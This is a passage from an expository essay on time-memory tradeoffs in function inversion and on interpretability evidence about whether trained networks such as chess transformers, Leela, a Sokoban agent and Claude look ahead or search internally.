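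An important exception is a program that tries every group of 300 users. It takes only a few lines of code and very little memory, but it runs for an immense time, so the circuit that unrolls all its steps is huge. If an observer knew that a device had little storage and saw it solve the hardest cases, they could infer from a limit on circuits that it had done a great deal of work at run time. To learn how much, they would need a theorem that counts storage and run-time work separately.

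### Reversing a function

Such theorems exist for the problem of running a function backward. A function *f* turns each whole number from 1 to *N* into a number in the same range. Given *y*, the task is to find an *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *y*. Someone who has stolen a scrambled password faces this problem. They can scramble a guess and compare the result with the stolen password, but the scrambling is designed to be hard to undo directly.

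One obvious method is to store a complete table of answers, which takes *N* entries but lets you find *x* almost at once. The other is to try every *x*, which needs no table but takes up to *N* evaluations of *f*. In 1980, Martin Hellman found ways to combine the two.

The easiest case is a permutation, a function that never gives the same result twice. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (2014) explains Hellman's construction for a permutation that forms one long cycle. Here is such a cycle with nine numbers, where each arrow leads from *x* to *f*(*x*):

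```
1 → 5 → 8 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 9 → 3 → 6 → 1
```

Before it receives any question, the device marks every third number, which gives 1, 2 and 9, and stores a link from each mark back to the one before. Suppose it then has to find the number that leads to 4. It applies *f* to 4 and gets 9, a mark whose stored link points back to 2. Applying *f* to 2 gives 7, and applying it to 7 gives 4, so the answer is 7. The device stored three links instead of nine answers and evaluated *f* three times.

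In general, *S* evenly spaced marks leave gaps of *N*/*S*, so the number of evaluations *T* is about *N*/*S* and doubles when the storage is halved.

A random function often maps two different numbers to the same result, so chains of numbers merge and then repeat the same numbers. If a table holds *m* chains of *t* numbers each, every number in a new chain has a chance of about *mt*/*N* of already being in the table, so a merger becomes likely once *mt*² approaches *N*. A single table should therefore hold only about *N*/*t*² chains, which cover *N*/*t* numbers.

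To cover nearly everything, Hellman's method uses about *t* such tables, each built with a slightly different variation of the function. The device stores only the two ends of each chain. At run time it goes through the tables one by one, as *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) describes, and spends about *t* evaluations on each. Leaving out constants, this gives

*S* = *t* × *N*/*t*² = *N*/*t* and *T* = *t* × *t* = *t*²,

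and therefore *T* × *S*² = *N*².

If *N* = 10¹² and *S* = 10⁸, where *S* counts stored numbers of about 40 bits each, the device has half a gigabyte of storage, while a complete table would need five terabytes. The device uses 10,000 tables, each with 10,000 chains of 10,000 numbers, and needs about 10⁸ evaluations to answer a question.

### The least work that any method needs

In 1990, Andrew Yao proved that the storage *S* and the number of evaluations *T* must satisfy roughly *S* × *T* ≥ *N* for any method. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (2026) gives the exact form, in which a device that stores *N* log *N* / *t* bits needs, on average, at least a number of evaluations proportional to *t*. With *N* = 10¹² and *S* = 10⁸, the minimum is about 10,000 evaluations.

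A counting argument shows why there must be such a limit. Listing all the values of a random permutation takes about *N* log *N* bits, and almost no permutation has a much shorter description. Suppose a device with *S* stored numbers could reverse the permutation using *T* evaluations. The permutation could then be described by the device's stored numbers and a partial list of values, because the device could fill in the missing ones. Filling in one value requires at most about *T* others, which have to stay in the list, so roughly one value in every *T* can be left out. This shortens the list by about *N*/*T* numbers. Since the whole description can't be much shorter than the full list, *S* has to be at least about *N*/*T*.

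For permutations, Hellman's method meets this limit. For other functions, a wide gap remains between the limit and the known methods. *Prism Tables* (2026) reduces Hellman's time for random functions by a factor of log *N*, which is about 40 here. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor's method works for every function, but its time *T* and storage *S* follow the formula *T* × *S*³ = *N*³.

| Function | Method | Evaluations with 10⁸ stored numbers | Yao's minimum |
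|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Hellman | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Random | Hellman | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| Random | *Prism Tables* | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| Any | Fiat and Naor | 10¹² | 10⁴ |

These figures leave out constants and, except for the factor of 40, logarithms. In the hardest cases, Fiat and Naor's method with this much storage is no better than trying every number. It starts to help with more storage, and if it stored 10⁹ numbers it would need 10⁹ evaluations.

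Many researchers have tried to raise Yao's minimum, but *Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion* (2021) reports that none had succeeded. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dmitry Kogan found that one reason is that any improvement would also prove new limits on a type of two-layer circuit, and such limits have been hard to prove. Inverting a random function could therefore require anywhere from ten thousand to a few million evaluations.

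Even the lower figure allows a much stronger conclusion than the limits on table size, which did not rule out a fast heuristic. If a device reliably reverses a random function on 10¹² numbers, and an observer has verified that it stores no more than half a gigabyte, it must evaluate the function thousands of times for each answer, however much preparation preceded it.

That statement holds only for a device that answers reliably. If the device has to answer only a fraction ε of the possible questions correctly, the limit for permutations falls to about *S* × *T* ≥ ε*N*. A plain table of 10⁸ answers covers one question in 10,000, and for that fraction the formula requires only about one evaluation. A few random questions would reveal that the table lacks most of the answers.

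### Black boxes and ordinary functions

Yao's theorem assumes that the device can learn about *f* only by evaluating it. An ordinary function has structure that allows shortcuts. If *f* adds 7 to every number and wraps around to 1 after *N*, a device can reverse it by subtracting 7, with no table and no evaluations. Success at reversing a function therefore implies run-time work only if nobody could have found a shortcut by reasoning or training.

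When a short program computes a function, as with real methods of scrambling passwords, it is hard to be sure that there is no fast shortcut for reversing it. If P and NP were equal, a fast program could reverse every such function. A proof that some family of them has no fast shortcut would therefore show that P and NP differ.

A truly random function has no shortcut, but a list of its values takes five terabytes, so a device with half a gigabyte cannot store it. The device would have to consult something outside itself for each evaluation, and an observer could count those requests directly, with little need for Yao's theorem. A network that works alone can only use a function compact enough to compute from its weights and input, and for such a function the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum number of evaluations.

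The theorem also counts every evaluation, whatever its purpose. When the device with the nine-number cycle moved from 4 to 9, it was following a chain, in which each step determined the next, until it reached a mark. It wasn't testing 9 as a possible answer. Its walk from 2 to 7 and on to 4 was closer to trial and error, since it stopped when it found a number that leads to 4, but it never chose between routes.

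If the device has almost no storage, Yao's limit rises to about *N* evaluations. With a random function in a black box, the device can then succeed only by trying numbers until one works. This is search in the sense of producing candidates and testing them. The observer can infer it if the device succeeds with almost no storage and no way to learn about *f* except by evaluating it. But the device tests only for a match with the *y* it was given, which requires no world model and no goal that lasts beyond the question.

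## What trained networks have been found to store and to compute

The disagreement over whether networks search is also about what training produces. Researchers can study this by measuring how much networks memorize and by reading and altering the signals inside them.

### How many bits a parameter holds

The arguments from size were based on every bit in a model's file, but training may not be able to use them all for storage. It is also hard to tell from a right answer whether a model memorized it or learned a rule that produces it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random strings, which follow no rule. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

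A trained model gives every possible string a probability *p*, and a standard compression method can use the model to encode that string in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a 704-bit string takes only 100 bits to encode this way, the model has memorized the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole training set, then repeated the experiment with larger sets. The total rose at first, then leveled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings.

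Small models of various shapes memorized an average of 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter was stored in 16 bits, and 3.8 when each was stored in 32. Doubling the storage therefore increased the amount memorized by less than 10%. Both figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training does not always find the best parameter values.

Other methods give different estimates. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier trained models on invented biographies and found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the work so far as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter using Morris's method with random labels instead of random strings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters,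 small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model. It reports 2.0 bits per parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, again as a lower bound.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts like "Paris is the capital of France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest network that learned them all. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width grew only logarithmically.

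This result seems compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter over the whole network. Basareh and colleagues count separately the part of the network that holds a row of numbers for every entity, and their larger datasets had more entities. Recording *N* random facts, each of which picks one of *n* objects, takes *N* log₂ *n* bits by any method. A row for every entity, with a width proportional to log *N*, provides about that much room. When the facts had some structure, such as relations that hold in both directions, the networks used it to store more of them.

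Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could memorize 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token prompts, nearly 300 times the number of bits. If only likely prompts count, a table of this size could cover prompts about eight words long, by Shieber's formula.

So the model can't contain a complete table, but it could store many answers to common questions. At Shieber's rate of 5 bits per word, a 200-word answer takes 1,000 bits, so 3.6 × 10¹² bits could hold 3.6 billion such answers. A tester who asks common questions therefore learns little about whether the model can work anything out.

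Training sets are also much larger than the models' capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text. In their own experiments with real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With still larger training sets, they memorized less of each passage and predicted new text better. One theory is that a model without room for every passage has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

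Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models completed it word for word. After training on enough text, the models did this about as often for passages outside the training set as for passages in it. Completing a training passage word for word is therefore weak evidence that a model stored it.

### Chess without a search program

Capacity measurements rule out only the complete lookup table. Researchers can distinguish the other possibilities more finely in chess, because they can use a strong program to find the best move and the continuation that makes it best. At least four procedures could produce a good move.

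| Procedure | How it would choose a move |
|---|---|
| Table | Find the position in a list and play the stored move |
| Heuristics | Apply rules to features of the board, such as an undefended piece |
| Look-ahead along one line | Follow one promising continuation to see whether it works |
| Comparison of candidates | Follow several continuations and choose the best |

Most strong chess programs combine a network that judges positions with a hand-written search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues asked how well a network could play without that search. They collected about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. They then had the program Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the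 chance of winning. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move.

To play, a program runs the network once for each of the roughly 30 legal moves and picks the move with the highest prediction. This is a search one move deep, like that of a program playing from an endgame tablebase, though people often describe it as chess without search. Any deeper search would have to happen inside the network.

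The largest network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is in the range of grandmasters there, but only 2299 against programs. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for all networks of this type because nobody has tested one in slow games.

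The network receives only the current board, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In a winning position, many moves score near 100%, and the network may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check positions where the five best moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish agreed with the scores, it chose among those five moves, so ordinary search helped the network finish these games.

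John Tromp has estimated that chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so the training set covers around one in 10³⁶. Most legal positions would never come up in a real game, so the overlap between the training and test positions is more informative. Of the positions in the test games, 14.7% also appeared in training, mostly from the opening. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions did, so a table of training positions would have failed on nearly all the puzzles, but the network solved 95.4% of them.

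Such a table also would not have fit in the network, which could memorize just under a billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Recording one of 30 moves for each of 530 million positions takes about 2.6 billion bits. Ruoss and colleagues' results therefore rule out a table of positions fairly decisively, but they don't distinguish between the other three procedures.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to name a move in a single pass, with no outside program comparing moves. They excluded from its training every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with. When they tested it on such positions, 97.2% of its moves were legal. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. The network had evidently learned how pieces move, and not just which moves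 are common.

Its ability to choose good moves declined more than its ability to follow the rules. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third out of six at ordinary chess. It came fifth at Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order, and last at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. On the boards full of knights and rooks, it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

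Shuffling the back row should do little harm to a program that searches, since it can explore the new position with the same rules. The network's decline suggests that it relied partly on heuristics suited to ordinary positions. But this is only weak evidence against an internal search, because a search also has to evaluate the positions it reaches, and a network trained on ordinary chess might evaluate strange ones poorly.

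### Looking inside Leela

More direct evidence has to come from inside a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program. Leela normally uses the network to guide a tree search, but they ran it alone, with one pass for each move. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At every layer, it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where the network holds information.

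The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move that comes later.

Their first method was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the first move no longer works. They then reran the puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If this makes the right move less probable, the original numbers carried information that the network used to choose it.

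They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the right move's probability to the combined probability of all the others. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square of the later move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

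They then studied attention heads, the components that move information between squares in a transformer. One head often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. The link between those two squares is one of the head's 4,096 connections. Cutting it alone lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as the knight. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the later move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

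Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the square of the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the first probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

### What a decoded move shows

The probe's success would not have been enough to show that the network looks ahead. A program could look up each position in a table that stores the whole winning line, such as "knight to g6, then rook to h4", and play the first move. A probe could read the rook move perfectly, but the program would only be retrieving it. The information a probe finds might also have no influence on the choice of move.

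An intervention can rule out the second possibility, because changing something unused, such as a comment in a program, has no effect. Changing the numbers for h4 changed how Leela's network rated the knight move, so the network must have used those numbers or something that depends on them.

But an intervention doesn't show how the network got the information. It might use a heuristic such as "give up the knight on g6 if the rook could then give checkmate on h4". Changing the information about h4 would then change the move, even though applying the rule doesn't involve considering another plan. Jenner and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against a table of positions and against rules that ignore later moves. They support look-ahead along one line, at least in hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the network compares several lines,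 and that they chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely.

### Does the network compare lines of play?

A network of this kind gives each legal move a score, and a program then plays the highest-scoring move. This compares candidates in a thin sense, but a network that labels photographs does the same with its labels. For stronger evidence of search, researchers would have to find that the network scores several moves according to what each leads to.

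*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves about equally good. Disturbing the network's activations for the follow-up move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network has information about both lines at once. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one of two strong candidates helps the other. Two independent heuristics, each favoring one move, would produce the same effect.

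Cruz also studied longer puzzles and found signs of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though the signs were faint at that distance. The head that carries information backward responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it came early or late in the line, which suggests a fairly general mechanism. But that head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and a different head mattered more in other lines, as one might expect from a set of specialized rules. Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

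*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the signals in a newer Leela network into features that each tend to respond to something recognizable, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two moves to which the network gave the highest probability, the paper lists the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both, and the overlap fell to 1.6% when one move was clearly more probable. Switching off a feature also affected other features on the same list much more than those on the other list.

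The network therefore processes different moves largely separately and at the same time. A search that evaluated candidate moves in parallel would produce this pattern, but so would a set of heuristics that favor different moves.

One of their examples supports the heuristic explanation. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. A program that tried every legal move and checked the resulting board would have found the checkmate. Lin and colleagues traced the network's error to White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When they switched off the feature that detects this pawn, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%.

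Such errors are common in puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. On these puzzles, Jenner and colleagues' tests gave results similar to those on solved puzzles. The square of the later move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

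In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the signals at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Overall, the last layer improves the network's play, raising its tournament rating from 1670 to 2268. Its bias toward safe moves seems to be a useful heuristic that sometimes overrides correct look-ahead.

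The network can also estimate the chance of winning from any position it receives. In 97% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it had chosen. A program that ran the network on both positions would therefore have chosen the right move over the wrong one. In a single pass, the network either did not make that comparison or did not act on it. This is the best evidence so far that Leela's network does not choose its moves by an internal search through their results, although it comes only from puzzles that the network failed.

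Training gives another explanation for the network's skill. Leela's network learned from records of how often a tree search had visited each move, so much of the searching behind its choices took place before run time. To get beyond this imitation, Miłosz and colleagues trained the strongest released network further by having it play itself without a tree search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the gain came mostly from puzzles where it had already ranked the right move second or third. A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. Since nearly all the experiments on look-ahead use puzzles, they may not show much about how these networks choose moves in ordinary positions.

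### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found more complete plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the level impossible to finish. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this game. Unlike Leela's network, a recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can continue a calculation from one time step to the next. The researchers gave their network rewards for progress but no model of the game and no search procedure. It solved more levels when they made it wait a few steps before moving, so they suspected that it was planning.

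In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design, with only 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels. They built probes for several facts about the future, then altered the network's state to change what each probe detected. F1 measures accuracy on a scale up to 100 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.

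| What the probe predicts | F1 | How often altering it changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Which way a box will move from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which way the player will move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe could predict the next box fairly well, but altering that information almost never changed what the network did. If Taufeeque and colleagues had used only probes, they could easily have mistaken the information for part of the plan. Altering the directions of the boxes had a much larger effect. A probe for the directions could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and the network followed altered directions in 82.5% of cases where at least one of the alternatives did not obviously trap the box. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025)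 independently redirected a network of this design by changing a key step of its plan in simple, handmade levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network's plan became longer and more accurate during extra waiting steps at the start of a level. Six extra steps increased the success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra steps, the network tended to push the first box too early in levels where that mistake is fatal. It also often walked in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster then than at other times. A table or a fixed set of rules that only looked at the board would give the same answer after any wait, so at least part of the plan must form at run time.

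The plan can also work on levels larger than those used in training. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, but after Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage with their probes, it solved a 13-by-17-square level.

The evidence that the network compares plans is much weaker. In one level, the probe first showed one route for a box and later another, so the network can revise a plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not find two complete plans at the same time, or any number representing how good a plan was. The benefit of waiting also did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm had to explore in the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not produce several plans and choose the best. Bush and colleagues thought the network's method strongly resembled a search that runs from both ends in parallel.

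Later work partly explains how both descriptions could be right. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network builds a route. The network has a set of numbers for each direction, and a high number at a square means the player will push a box from there in that direction. The network extends these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. Each extension matches how a push changes a box's position, so the network contains part of a world model. Negative numbers at obstacles discourage routes that run into them.

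In a straight corridor with a box at one end and a goal at the other, two chains of "push right" would grow until they met. The network would then have a plan that nobody had stored, without evaluating a second one. If the corridor forked, chains might grow along both branches, and the network would need a way to select one. If it selected the branch that got closer to the goal, it would be comparing candidates, though these would be partial routes rather than whole plans. This network comes closer to search than Leela's does in the published experiments, and it can also spend more steps on a hard problem, which Leela's cannot.

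### Arithmetic by many small rules

Researchers have found that language models use heuristics even where a short exact method exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons, or individual units, that matter most when a model does arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron near the end of a model raises the scores of the tokens "5", "05" and "005". Nikankin and colleagues classify it both by the digits of the answer and by a range from 4 to 6.

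For 47 + 35, one neuron might favor answers between 75 and 90, and another might favor answers that end in 2. Only 82 fits both rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of such rules account for most of the models' accuracy. Such a model doesn't store a separate entry for each sum, carry digits as children learn to do at school, or try out possible answers and check them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar division of labor in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, using what amounts to a small table of digit sums. The whole procedure is not a lookup table, but it contains one, like Harwood's program for squaring last digits.

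### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The same researchers found that the model planned ahead when it wrote poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the second line. A model that chose only the next word at each step would have had to find a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

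When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affects the words before it, which is good evidence that the model looks ahead along one line.

This case also includes two candidates at once, which Taufeeque and colleagues looked for in Sokoban and did not find. But both words rhyme with "grab it", so a heuristic that activates familiar rhymes would activate both without evaluating either. Researchers could test whether the model compares them by choosing first lines that make one of the rhymes much harder to fit into a sensible sentence. If signals about how the second line would continue weakened the feature for that word before the line began, the model would be evaluating its candidates by what they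 lead to.
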